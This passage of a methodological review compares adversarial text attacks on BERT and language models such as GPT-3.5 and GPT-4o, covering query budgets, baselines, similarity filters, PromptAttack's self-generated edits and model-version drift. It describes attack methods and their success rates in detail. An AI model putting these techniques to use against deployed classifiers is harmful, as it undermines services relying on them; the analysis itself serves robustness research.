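Maheshwary and colleagues designed their method for small query budgets, and their results show that limiting queries can reverse a ranking. Without a limit, PWWS flipped BERT's prediction on 97.5% of long film reviews, using 1,584 queries on average, while their method flipped 96.4% using 563. With a limit of 1,000 queries, their method succeeded on at least 200 more of the 500 test reviews than any older method, including PWWS.

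Their method saves queries by doing more computation on the attacker's side. A separate neural network, trained on other data, estimates which words matter, and a sentence encoder groups nearly identical edits so that the attack queries only one from each group. On average this cut the number of queries by 75% but only halved the running time. A query budget counts only calls to the victim model, not the attacker's own computation. That is the right measure when the victim is a commercial service that charges for each call or blocks heavy users, but running time may matter more to a researcher who runs everything on one machine.

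The average number of queries a method needs also depends on the texts. In *Learning to Attack*, Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) reported that the particle swarm attack needs more than 2,000 queries per adversarial example and called this impractical against real systems. On Yelp, the benchmark's averages for BERT range from 20,000 to 62,000, and Maheshwary and colleagues measured 73,000. All three sets of figures can be accurate, because longer texts and more permitted replacements require more queries.

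With a limited query budget, an attack that uses only labels can beat one that uses confidence scores. Yu and colleagues tested attacks on BERT with four synonyms per word and a budget of 2,000 queries per text. Their label-only attack succeeded on 63.2% of Yelp reviews, compared with 47.9% for particle swarm and 36.6% for the genetic algorithm, both of which used the scores. A Yelp review has about 150 words, so one round of particle swarm takes up to 600 queries for one member of the population. The search runs out of queries before making many changes, even though Yu and colleagues adjusted the population size to help.

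On short film reviews, particle swarm was slightly ahead, at 74.4% against 73.1%. As the query budget increased on long film reviews, the success rates of both score-based methods rose quickly but remained below that of the label-only attack. An attack benefits from more information about the victim model only if it has enough queries to use it.

### When a small budget makes a defence look better

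The choice of budget matters most when a test compares an ordinary model with a defended one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) measured this effect on retrievers, which search engines use to score how relevant a passage is to a query. A retriever assigns a score instead of a label, so an attack succeeds when an edited irrelevant passage ranks first. The attack inserted, deleted and swapped characters, and duplicated, deleted and swapped words.

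Two beam search attacks targeted a base model and a version trained heavily against the same kind of edits. The smaller attack kept 8 texts, tried 8 variants of each, and ran for at most 128 steps. The larger one kept 16 texts, tried 16 variants of each, and ran for at most 512 steps.

| Model | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 9.3% | 78.0% |

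The training appears to have solved most of the problem only when the attack uses the smaller search. The percentages fit 291 attacked passages, of which 27 reached the top of the ranking with the smaller search and 227 with the larger one. The smaller search could score about 8,000 texts per passage and the larger one about 131,000, or 16 times as many. The difference between the two models falls from 63 points with the smaller search to 22 with the larger one.

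Tamber and colleagues conclude that weak attacks give a false sense of robustness, but the training did lengthen the attacks. In their tests, the average number of edit steps per attack, with each failure counted as 512, rose roughly fourfold, from 63 for the base model to 263 for the trained one. A search that stopped after 128 steps recorded most of those longer attacks as failures.

A very large budget can also hide a difference between models. Another attack, which uses gradients to swap word fragments, had a 100% success rate against both models. The improvement appeared only in the average number of steps, which rose from 16 to 24.

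The size of the effect may not carry over to text classifiers. The larger search had a larger search space as well as a larger budget, and because each step makes another edit, it could also change the passage much more. The attack had no similarity limit, and one of the published examples took 407 edits and ended in long strings of nonsense. If an attack on a classifier may change each word only once and must stay close to the original, it runs out of permitted edits much sooner. But the same problem can arise in any of these tests. If a defence makes each edit less effective, a search with a small budget will stop before it reaches the wrong label, and the test will count a slower attack as a failed one.

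### Label-only attacks on tight budgets

The most recent comparison at small budgets is by Guo and colleagues, who published their label-only attack LBA in July 2026. They set three budgets for each dataset, based on the average number of queries TextFooler needs on that dataset, and counted every query, including those used to find a first successful edit. The table gives the success rates against BERT at the three budgets, with one figure for all the label-only attacks because they share a random start.

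| Texts | Query budgets | TextFooler | Label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50, 100, 150 | 13.7%, 51.9%, 73.2% | 90.7%, 93.6%, 94.6% |
| AG News stories | 100, 200, 300 | 16.1%, 36.2%, 55.9% | 78.0%, 86.0%, 87.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 200, 400, 600 | 32.2%, 63.0%, 80.1% | 97.1%, 99.4%, 99.6% |
| Long film reviews | 400, 700, 1,000 | 40.3%, 66.0%, 75.0% | 87.3%, 88.8%, 93.3% |

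The percentages fit denominators of 482, 472, 487 and 268 texts, so they probably cover only inputs that BERT had labelled correctly, and the sample of long film reviews was probably smaller than the 500 texts that the paper reports.

Raising the budget from 50 to 150 queries increases TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews by 60 percentage points. With 50 queries, the attack uses about 20 to rank the words of a typical review, and the first word it tries to replace can have up to 50 candidate replacements. The label-only attacks skip the ranking, and their success rates depend much less on the budget.

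This doesn't establish that label-only attacks are stronger. They probably search a larger space, because their random start filters replacements only by part of speech, while TextFooler also checks how similar the new sentence is to the original. They also change more words. At 50 queries, the four older label-only attacks had changed 22% to 31% of the words in a short review, compared with 11% in TextFooler's few successes.

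After the random start, most label-only attacks use the rest of their budget to go through the words one at a time, without revisiting earlier choices. LBA instead keeps proposing random changes to the words that the random start replaced. It decides whether to query the model with each proposal based on the proposal's similarity to the original, its fluency, and how often changes at that position have produced a wrong label so far. The share of words changed depends strongly on the budget.

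| Attack on short film reviews | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 31.0% | 27.2% | 24.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| LeapAttack | 23.6% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| LBA | 14.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% |

LBA changes the fewest words at every budget, but its lead over the next best attack shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.4. Among the four older attacks, TextHoaxer drops from first place at 50 queries to third at 150, while HQA-Attack rises from third to first.

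Guo and colleagues also checked the labels by having ten volunteers label 50 texts per attack, edited with the middle budget. The volunteers gave LBA's texts the original label 90.6% of the time on long film reviews but only 70.4% on short ones, and the older attacks scored between 62.8% and 67.5%. Guo and colleagues take these results to confirm that LBA preserves the meaning. This is doubtful for short reviews, although it is hard to say how many of the wrong labels are ordinary mistakes without knowing the volunteers' accuracy on the unedited reviews.

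They do give that baseline for GPT-4o, which labelled 91.5% of the original short reviews correctly and gave the original label to 66.2% of the texts LBA made with 50 queries. After the previous section's correction for labelling mistakes, the share of changed labels is about 30%, which lowers the success rate from 90.7% to about 63%. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o may make more mistakes on awkward texts than on ordinary ones.

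Attacks on prompted language models used only the smallest query budgets. Against a version of GPT-4o, the label-only attacks succeeded on 71.7% of short film reviews with 50 queries per text and on 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200. The rates against BERT at the same budgets were 90.7% and 97.1%. Because these attacks begin with random replacements, a larger budget would give them more chances to find a first success and could narrow the gap between the two models.

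## Choosing the baseline attacks

An attack's success rate needs a baseline. An attack that succeeds on 60% of its texts has added very little if random typos succeed on 55% of the same texts, but a lot if the best earlier attack reaches only 20% under the same conditions. Comparing it with random typos measures its gain over random edits, while comparing it with the best earlier attack measures its improvement on previous work.

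### Random edits

Random edits use no information from the victim model, so they measure how often it errs on text changed without targeting its weak points. Any attack that searches for weak points should do better with the same number of tries.

The number of tries matters a great deal. For *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) made at least 100 edited versions of each text at each strength of edit. Their rule-based attacks edit by preset rules without consulting the model, which is close to random editing. Their score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores to find the most important words and edit those. The average-case accuracy is the share of edited versions that the model labels correctly. The worst-case accuracy counts a text only if the model labels every version of it correctly. In one test, a RoBERTa classifier with a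 clean accuracy of 95.3% scored as follows on the smallest edits:

| Attack | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| Score-based | 71.7% | 66.3% |

A single random rule-based edit succeeds about 5% of the time, and a single score-based edit about 25%. With 100 tries each, the rates are about 63% and 30%. The score-based attack probably keeps editing the same few words, so its 100 versions are much alike, while the rule-based edits are spread over the whole text. A paper that gave its own score-based attack 100 tries and the rule-based baseline only one would report 30% against 5%, although the baseline succeeds about twice as often as the attack when both get 100 tries.

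### A simple greedy attack

A new attack usually has several parts, and comparing it with a simpler version shows which parts are worth including. For search methods, greedy search is the natural baseline. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, greedy search outperformed the genetic algorithm with far fewer queries, so the genetic algorithm alone is a weak baseline for a new search method.

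The same idea applies to any other component. SEP-Attack (Liu et al., 2026) generates its edited texts using four models other than the victim. A formula picks several varied sets of weights for the four models, and the attack then ranks the resulting texts and tries the top ten on the victim. When Liu and colleagues replaced the formula with random weights, the success rate against BERT fell from 58.8% to 57.3% on news stories, a difference of about seven texts. On Yelp reviews, random weights gave a success rate of 89.7%.

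The full attack's Yelp figure is 99.1% in the comparison with random weights, but 93.0% in the main results and in both tests of the attack's settings. The 99.1% is probably a copying error, because it is also the main result for long film reviews. Without the ranking step, the attack reached 92.7% on Yelp, so ranking adds either 6.4 points or 0.3. On news stories, it adds 0.4.

### The strongest earlier attack

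A new attack has to beat the best existing one to count as an advance. It is easy to run an existing attack from a library recipe, but many comparisons go wrong this way. The TextAttack documentation recommends against comparing recipes as packaged because their constraints are set in different ways and at different thresholds. A recipe with a higher success rate may have a better search method, a better source of replacement words, or just looser constraints. For example, the recipe for the particle swarm attack lists no similarity constraint.

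Yoo and colleagues argue that a new search method must be tested in the same search space as the method it claims to improve on. In the worst violation they describe, a 2019 paper claimed that its sampling method was better than the genetic attack, but only the genetic attack had constraints to preserve meaning. The papers that introduced PWWS and the particle swarm attack kept the search space the same but compared only a few search methods.

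An earlier attack's published success rate can't replace rerunning the attack, because it was measured on a different model and sample, and often under different constraints. The published rate may also be too high. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) argue in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* that the success of TextFooler, BAE, TextBugger, PWWS and DeepWordBug is exaggerated. Chen and colleagues hired annotators to judge the output of three typical attacks. The annotators found only 25.5% of the edited texts valid for the attack using context-based replacements, 20.0% for the one using synonyms and 31.5% for the one using typos. A new attack that makes careful edits could therefore have a lower success rate than such a baseline and still find more real errors.

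### Human attackers

A person can look for edits that a program would never generate. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo et al., 2021), 43 crowd workers attacked a RoBERTa model that classified long film reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. They saw how the prediction moved after each change, and the interface highlighted the words that mattered most to the model.

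The researchers then ran four TextAttack recipes on the same 170 reviews, and other people rated the sentiment of the edited texts. The success rates below are shares of all 170 reviews. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and the query counts are averages over successful edits that kept the sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Success with sentiment kept | Queries |
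|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |

People rank third by raw success rate and last when the sentiment must stay the same. The workers evidently found the rules hard to follow. In an earlier task, where they could change words without regard to meaning or grammar, they succeeded on 86% of the reviews.

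The 11 queries counted for people leave out those the interface used to highlight words, so people look more efficient than they were. Highlighting takes one query per word, or about 200 for a typical long review, and TextFooler's 515 queries include a similar ranking of the words. Mozes and colleagues warn against comparing the success rates directly, because nobody can try thousands of edits by hand, and they suggest limiting the programs to as many tries as people had. That limit would be equally unfair, because with 11 queries TextFooler could not finish ranking the words of a long review, and its success rate would be close to zero.

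The recipes also ran with their default settings. The 61-point gap between TextFooler and the genetic attack is therefore mostly due to their different constraints, since the genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler's when Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints. We can also infer little about people or the genetic attack from people's higher raw success rate.

Human attackers are most useful for checking a low success rate. If people find valid edits where programs found almost none under strict constraints, the programs missed real weaknesses. If people find none either, that is weaker evidence of robustness, because people work slowly and few researchers can pay for a thorough search. The workers in this study needed an average of 111 minutes for four reviews.

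### Fixed adversarial sets

A fixed adversarial set needs only one prediction per text. Every model gets the same texts, and people may have checked the labels in advance, as they did for much of AdvGLUE. Such a set is useful for comparing models and for checking whether weaknesses of earlier models persist in later ones. It is a poor measure of how well a model would withstand attacks designed for it. The texts were chosen because they fooled other models, so a low attack success rate shows only that those edits rarely fool the model being tested.

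The best-known comparison between fixed sets and a new attack is in Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), *An LLM Can Fool Itself*. Their attack, PromptAttack, has the victim model write its own adversarial texts. For each input, the model receives the text, its correct label and a request for a small edit that keeps the meaning but changes the model's own classification. There are nine kinds of edit, three each for characters, words and whole sentences. The model classifies all nine results, and the attack keeps one that the model misclassifies. If there are several, it keeps the one with the highest BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to the original. In one case, adding a smiley to a sarcastic negative review made GPT-3.5 label it positive. A second version of the attack also shows the model five examples of each kind of edit.

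Xu, Kong and colleagues compared PromptAttack with two fixed sets of adversarial texts, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. They used the same five tasks as AdvGLUE, with two test sets for MNLI. Wang, Xu and colleagues had made AdvGLUE against BERT and RoBERTa. AdvGLUE++, released in 2023, contains texts from five character-level and word-level attacks on three open language models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The success rates against GPT-3.5 are shares of the inputs it labelled correctly before the edit, and the PromptAttack figures are for the version with examples.

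| Task | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack | AdvGLUE++, unfiltered | PromptAttack, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.0% | 5.2% | 75.2% | 28.3% | 94.1% |
| QQP | 14.8% | 8.7% | 39.6% | 37.6% | 49.5% |
| MNLI, matched | 25.3% | 6.7% | 46.0% | 34.4% | 56.4% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 34.8% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 44.6% | 52.0% |
| RTE | 23.1% | 4.2% | 36.1% | 51.8% | 43.4% |
| QNLI | 22.0% | 5.0% | 49.0% | 38.7% | 59.5% |
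| Average | 25.5% | 6.6% | 48.3% | 39.2% | 59.2% |

With the filter on, PromptAttack has an average attack success rate of 48.3%, nearly twice that of AdvGLUE and seven times that of AdvGLUE++. Xu, Kong and colleagues conclude that PromptAttack is much more powerful and that fixed sets like the other two probably do not measure the robustness of a model like GPT-3.5.

The results support the second conclusion better than the first. PromptAttack is adaptive, because GPT-3.5 writes the edits and the attack selects among them by GPT-3.5's answers. Nobody had selected the texts in the two fixed sets for their effect on GPT-3.5. Almost any attack with access to the victim model's answers should beat reused texts, so PromptAttack's lead does not show that it is better than TextFooler, or random typos, run directly against GPT-3.5.

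Xu, Kong and colleagues considered existing attacks too resource-intensive to run on such a large model. This is a fair objection to attacks that need thousands of queries, but a baseline can use far fewer. PromptAttack makes up to 18 calls per text, nine to write the edits and nine to classify them. Classifying 18 random edits of each text would have taken no more calls, and it would have shown how much the model's own writing contributes to the attack's success.

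### What the filter does to the comparison

The filter has two rules. One limits the share of words that an edit may change to 15%. The other sets a minimum BERTScore for each task, equal to the average score of AdvGLUE's own texts and always between 0.92 and 0.94. The two rules did not apply to everything:

| Source of the texts | Limit on words changed | Minimum BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | None | None |
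| AdvGLUE++ | 15% | None |
| PromptAttack, character and word edits | 15% | AdvGLUE's average |
| PromptAttack, sentence edits | None | AdvGLUE's average |

Without the filter, AdvGLUE++'s success rate rises from 6.6% to 39.2% and PromptAttack's from 48.3% to 59.2%. PromptAttack's lead shrinks from 42 points to 20, and on RTE AdvGLUE++ moves ahead, 51.8% to 43.4%. AdvGLUE++ faced no minimum BERTScore in the main comparison, so the limit on changed words accounts for its entire drop under the filter. PromptAttack's sentence edits were exempt from that limit. One of them, changing the sentence structure, was its most successful single edit on SST-2 when the model had examples to follow, with a success rate of 48.9%.

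The exemptions do not all favour PromptAttack. AdvGLUE's texts were exempt from the filter because their creators had already filtered them, but many would have failed it, since the minimum BERTScore is the average for AdvGLUE's texts.

Xu, Kong and colleagues reply that success rates without the filter are meaningless, because an adversarial text has to keep the original meaning. They show five RTE texts from AdvGLUE++ with BERTScores below 0.85. In one, "Rock band Phish holds final concert in Vermont" has become "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green". In another, the description of Euro-Disney as a theme park outside Paris has become "a theme mungo outside genus".

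They are right that texts like these are no evidence that GPT-3.5 makes mistakes, but such texts are no evidence of robustness either, and the filtered rate counts them as if they were. When a text fails the filter, the test replaces it with the original, which the model had labelled correctly, so the result counts as a failed attack. If 80% of a set's texts exceeded the word limit, its success rate could be at most 20%, even if every remaining text fooled the model. The 6.6% for AdvGLUE++ therefore depends heavily on how many of its texts were within a limit that its makers had not applied.

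It would be better either to report the success rate among the texts that pass the filter, along with how many pass, or to rerun the attacks behind AdvGLUE++ with the filter as a constraint. The search could then try another edit when one fails the filter, which isn't possible with a fixed set of texts.

Xu, Kong and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, with the same minimum BERTScore for all the texts and no word limit. With a minimum of 0.95 on QNLI, PromptAttack still succeeded on almost 48% of the inputs, while each of the two fixed sets succeeded on less than 10%. On RTE, AdvGLUE++ overtook PromptAttack only when the minimum was 0.85 or lower. So PromptAttack does outperform the fixed sets among texts that stay close to the original by this measure.

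The measure itself is weak, however, as the example of "a complete success" and "a complete failure" showed, and the paper reports no human labels for PromptAttack's texts. In one of its examples, the edit may have changed the review's sentiment. The original review calls the film *Chelsea Walls* an endurance challenge with virtually no interesting elements. The edited version says that "despite lacking any interesting elements" the film is "exhilarating", and GPT-3.5 labelled it positive, as some readers would.

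The filter also changes which version of PromptAttack looks better. On GPT-3.5, adding examples of edits raises the filtered average from 42.5% to 48.3% but lowers the unfiltered average from 59.9% to 59.2%. The examples apparently help GPT-3.5 write edits that pass the filter, without making it easier to fool.

### Nine tries against one

PromptAttack succeeds on a text if any of its nine edits does, while the fixed sets get one try per text. The separate results for the nine edits show how much this helps. For SST-2, without examples in the request to the model, their success rates against GPT-3.5 are:

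| Level | Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Typos in up to two words | 4.3% |
| Characters | Up to two changed letters | 17.8% |
| Characters | Up to two extra characters at the end | 3.9% |
| Words | Up to two synonyms | 1.4% |
| Words | Up to two deleted words | 4.9% |
| Words | Up to two added neutral words | 21.7% |
| Sentence | A meaningless user name at the end | 22.4% |
| Sentence | A paraphrase | 10.4% |
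| Sentence | A different sentence structure | 17.6% |

The best edit succeeds 22% of the time and the nine together 56%. If the nine tries were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₉)

With the rates above, the product is 0.319, which gives a predicted success rate of 68%. The actual rate is 12 points lower because the tries are not independent. Some reviews state their opinion so plainly that no small edit changes the prediction, while others are so ambiguous that several edits do. Successes therefore cluster on the same reviews, where a second or third success does not raise the overall rate.

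Suppose, for example, that each of nine edits succeeds on 10% of all texts. If every text is equally vulnerable, at least one of the nine succeeds on 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, of texts. If half of the texts are immune and each edit has a 20% chance on the other half, each edit still succeeds on 10% of all texts, but at least one of the nine succeeds on only 43%.

The other tasks have the same pattern, with larger gaps:

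| Task | Best single edit | Nine together | Nine, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 22.4% | 56.0% | 68% |
| QQP | 12.5% | 37.0% | 55% |
| MNLI, matched | 17.8% | 44.0% | 65% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 18.8% | 43.5% | 65% |
| RTE | 11.1% | 34.3% | 51% |
| QNLI | 12.2% | 40.4% | 54% |

The formula cannot predict the combined rate, but it shows that nine weak edits, each succeeding on a tenth of the texts, can together reach a success rate of 40% or more. Averaged over the tasks, the best single edit reaches 14.6% without examples and 17.0% with them. Both are below AdvGLUE's 25.5%, so PromptAttack's lead over AdvGLUE depends on having nine tries.

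### How much comes from adapting to the victim

Another experiment in the paper helps to separate the effect of several tries from the effect of having the victim model write the edits. Xu, Kong and colleagues took the texts that Llama2-7B, a much smaller model, had written to attack itself and tried them on GPT-3.5, again keeping the best of nine. None of these runs used examples of edits.

| Texts tried on GPT-3.5 | Tries per text | Average success rate |
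|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE, made against BERT and RoBERTa | 1 | 25.5% |
| PromptAttack texts written by Llama2-7B | 9 | 38.2% |
| PromptAttack texts written by GPT-3.5 | 9 | 42.5% |

Reused texts with nine tries reach 38.2%, only 4.4 points less than texts that GPT-3.5 wrote for the purpose. On RTE they do slightly better, at 34.5% against 34.3%. The difference between AdvGLUE and the Llama2-7B texts is harder to interpret, because the edits and the filter rules change along with the number of tries. But having the victim write the texts evidently matters less than the paper's title suggests. It matters more that the victim's answers show which of the nine edits worked.

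The reverse test supports the same conclusion. Texts written by GPT-3.5 succeeded against Llama2-7B on 64.9% of inputs, compared with 50.8% for Llama2-7B's own texts. GPT-3.5 was given example edits in this test, but examples had made Llama2-7B's own attack worse, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 writes more effective adversarial texts. The six figures for a third test, in which Llama2-13B classified texts written by Llama2-7B, are best ignored. They are identical to those for Llama2-13B attacking itself, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

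If each model attacks itself, comparisons between models can mislead, because a model that writes poor attacks will look robust. Xu, Kong and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is more robust than Llama2, but in the version of the attack with examples, self-attacks succeed 48.3% of the time on GPT-3.5 and only 40.1% on Llama2-7B. They explain that Llama2-7B tended to copy the layout of the examples, joining the old sentence and the new one with an arrow, and that the filter rejected these texts. When both models face the same texts written by GPT-3.5, the success rate is 48.3% on GPT-3.5 and 64.9% on Llama2-7B. On AdvGLUE, the rates are 25.5% and 37.6%. A common set of texts is therefore the better test for ranking models, even though it underestimates what an adaptive attack could do to each of them.

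### Baselines in recent attack papers

Chen and colleagues complain that researchers usually pick the attack for a robustness test by intuition, or rely on one attack or one fixed set, which covers only a few of a model's weaknesses. Their framework instead uses eight kinds of edit: typos, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, words that fit the context, changed word endings, changed syntax and irrelevant additions. It labels each as typical of ordinary users, attackers or both. For example, it labels typos as both, synonyms as ordinary use and irrelevant additions as malicious. These labels are a sensible basis for choosing baselines, because testing a spam filter requires different attacks from testing a review classifier.

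Recent attack papers include many baselines. Liu and colleagues compare SEP-Attack with eight other attacks, ranging from DeepWordBug (2018) to more recent label-only attacks. Like SEP-Attack, two of the eight, Ensemble and HAWR, prepare their texts on other models and get ten tries on the victim model. The other six query the victim as they search and get 100 tries.

The older attacks get 100 queries and SEP-Attack gets ten, but 100 is still a severe limit for some of them. TextFooler scored 7.1% on long film reviews because it ran out of queries. This result is fair for an attacker who has only 100 queries, but it does not show that TextFooler is weak in general. SEP-Attack's ten queries do not include those it makes to its own four models.

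Liu and colleagues use fewer baselines when the victims are language models. For Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, they compare SEP-Attack only with Ensemble and HAWR. Against GPT-3.5 on Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeds 64.4% of the time and the better baseline 16.3%. Their test on Alibaba's sentiment service suggests that this comparison may greatly overstate SEP-Attack's advantage over existing attacks. SEP-Attack succeeded 64.1% of the time there, 45 points more than Ensemble and HAWR but only four more than LeapAttack, a label-only attack which they left out of the language-model tests.

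Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, use ten baselines in all. For their tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, they use five that need only labels. Their attack, TDOA, sends the victim model 50 texts to label, trains a small stand-in model on those labels, and prepares edits that fool the stand-in. They report results with one try per text and with five. The texts are tweets with six possible emotions and film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. CE Attack, the strongest baseline in every case, averaged between 12 and 17 queries per text.

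| Victim and texts | TDOA, one try | TDOA, five tries | CE Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tweets | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, film reviews | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.1, tweets | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1, film reviews | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8% |

With one try, TDOA loses to CE Attack in all four tests. With five, it wins all four, though once by only half a percentage point. Extra tries again help less than they would if they were independent. Five independent tries, each with a 40.8% chance of success, would succeed on 93% of the tweets, but the actual figure is 63.7%. The later candidates are probably weaker than the first and tend to succeed on the same easy texts.

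Some of the other baseline figures are doubtful. For GPT-4.1, the success rates, similarity scores and query counts of HQA-Attack and LeapAttack are identical on the tweets and the film reviews, which is almost certainly a mistake in the table. The attacks also differ in how closely they keep to the original text. On the film reviews, LimeAttack has the highest similarity scores and the lowest success rate against GPT-4o, so its stricter edits may explain part of its low success rate.

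Neither paper says whether the older attacks were tuned, although both describe tuning their own. Liu and colleagues tried three values for how far SEP-Attack may exceed its limit on changes before it restores some of the original words. On news stories, the success rate was 50.2% with the lowest value and 58.8% with the one they chose. Wang, Liang and colleagues varied the number of groups into which TDOA sorts the victim's labels, and the average success rate rose from 38% with two groups to 50% with four. They chose three groups to keep the edits closer to the original. Changing one setting can thus raise the success rate by 9 to 12 points, as much as the gains claimed for many new attacks over old ones.

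An old attack also needs enough queries to work as intended. In the TDOA tests, HQA-Attack used about seven queries per text and succeeded on 36.3% of the film reviews against GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues allowed it 100 queries per text, and it succeeded on 61.4% of short film reviews against BERT. The victim models and label sets also differ, so the number of queries is only one possible reason for the gap.

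## Model version, task prompt, size and random variation

Two papers can report success rates "on BERT" or "on GPT-3.5" for different classifiers. Each fine-tuning run of BERT produces its own checkpoint, the saved set of weights that the tester attacks. Morris and colleagues' two success rates for TextFooler on short film reviews, 86.6% and 91.1%, probably come from two such checkpoints. A company that hosts a model can replace it under the same name, or withdraw it, after which nobody can repeat the test. With a prompted model, the result also depends on the prompt and the sampling settings.

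### Dated versions under one name

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, gave the same adversarial texts to three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The texts came from AdvGLUE, the fixed adversarial set made against BERT and RoBERTa. For each version they calculated the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = (accuracy on unedited texts − accuracy on adversarial texts) / accuracy on unedited texts

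Unlike an attack success rate, this figure can be negative, because a model may get more of the adversarial texts right than of the unedited ones.

| Task and prompt | June 2023 version | November 2023 version | January 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, no examples in the prompt | 38.5% | 45.0% | 28.0% |
| SST-2, three examples | 36.1% | 56.6% | 37.4% |
| MNLI, no examples | 6.3% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
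| MNLI, three examples | −3.3% | 10.9% | 11.7% |
| QNLI, no examples | 14.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| QNLI, three examples | 7.8% | 9.1% | 10.9% |

On the same sentiment texts with the same prompt, performance dropped by 28% for one version of GPT-3.5 and 45% for another. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are not reliably better. On SST-2 with no examples in the prompt, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 had a drop of 46.2%, compared with 26% to 29% for the three earlier versions.

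Some of these differences have little to do with adversarial texts. Without examples in the prompt, the November 2023 version labelled 18.9% of the unedited SST-2 sentences correctly, while the other two versions scored 87.4% and 74.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so misclassifying the sentiment can't be the only reason for the low score. Liu, Cong and colleagues found that the model's answers often didn't follow the required format, and their test limited each answer to one token (a word or part of a word).

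The RTE results look suspicious for a similar reason. With three examples in the prompt, the drop on adversarial texts is 19.7% for all three versions of GPT-3.5 and all four versions of GPT-4. The seven results would be very unlikely to match so exactly unless all the versions gave nearly every text the same label. The 19.7% would then depend only on how often that label is correct in the two sets of texts.

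Liu, Cong and colleagues also ran their tests every week from late January 2024 on the undated model name "gpt-3.5-turbo". On 16 February, OpenAI switched that name from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. Between the tests of 12 and 19 February, accuracy without examples in the prompt fell on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI and rose on QQP, for both unedited and adversarial texts. Anyone who ran an experiment partly before and partly after the switch attacked two different classifiers under the same name. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, and its name referred to a single version throughout. The PromptAttack experiments used another version of GPT-3.5, from March 2023, so their results can't be combined with any column of the table.

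Training a model for an unrelated purpose can change how well it classifies text. When Liu, Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 examples of safe behaviour, it refused far more harmful requests, but its score on SST-2 fell from 83.8% to 52.2%. They suspect that safety work had a similar effect on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which was the best of the three at resisting harmful requests.

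A new version can also leave the success rate unchanged. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of decider-2b, an open model that chooses among fixed answers. The newer version is the older one after 384 steps of reinforcement learning. On the 4,380 edited texts that were valid tests of both, the attack success rate was 45.7% for each version, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.5 to 0.6 percentage points.

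### The task prompt

Xu, Kong and colleagues ran PromptAttack, in which the victim model writes its own adversarial texts, with four task prompts. Two prompts give the model a plain instruction and two assign it a role, and one of each kind also includes worked examples of the task. The rates below are shares of the inputs the model labelled correctly before the attack, and they are for the version of the attack without example edits. The four middle columns are for Llama2-7B.

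| Task | Instruction | Role | Instruction, examples | Role, examples | GPT-3.5, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62.0% | 73.2% | 62.3% | 69.6% | 54.7% to 57.3% |
| QQP | 7.5% | 31.8% | 17.2% | 38.6% | 34.1% to 41.5% |
| MNLI, matched | 51.8% | 48.4% | 78.6% | 73.8% | 38.5% to 50.1% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 50.6% | 55.3% | 93.6% | 83.9% | 38.2% to 49.3% |
| RTE | 30.7% | 18.8% | 52.1% | 37.5% | 30.8% to 38.9% |
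| QNLI | 5.2% | 6.8% | 87.8% | 82.7% | 35.7% to 43.2% |

On mismatched MNLI, the same attack succeeds between 51% and 94% of the time on Llama2-7B, depending on the prompt, and between 38% and 49% on GPT-3.5. The effect is more extreme on QNLI, where the prompt changes which model looks more robust. With the plain instruction, the success rate is 5% on Llama2-7B and 40% on GPT-3.5; with examples added, the rates are 88% and 43%. The paper's main results average over the four prompts, which gives Llama2-7B a rate of 45.6% on QNLI, far from its rate with any single prompt.

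PromptAttack can pick a different edit for each task prompt, which might explain part of the spread in its success rates. But AdvGLUE's texts are fixed, and its success rate against Llama2-7B on mismatched MNLI still ranges from 39% to 86% across prompts, so most of the effect comes from the prompt itself.

The very low rates on QNLI are evidence of robustness only if the clean accuracy with those prompts was well above guessing.

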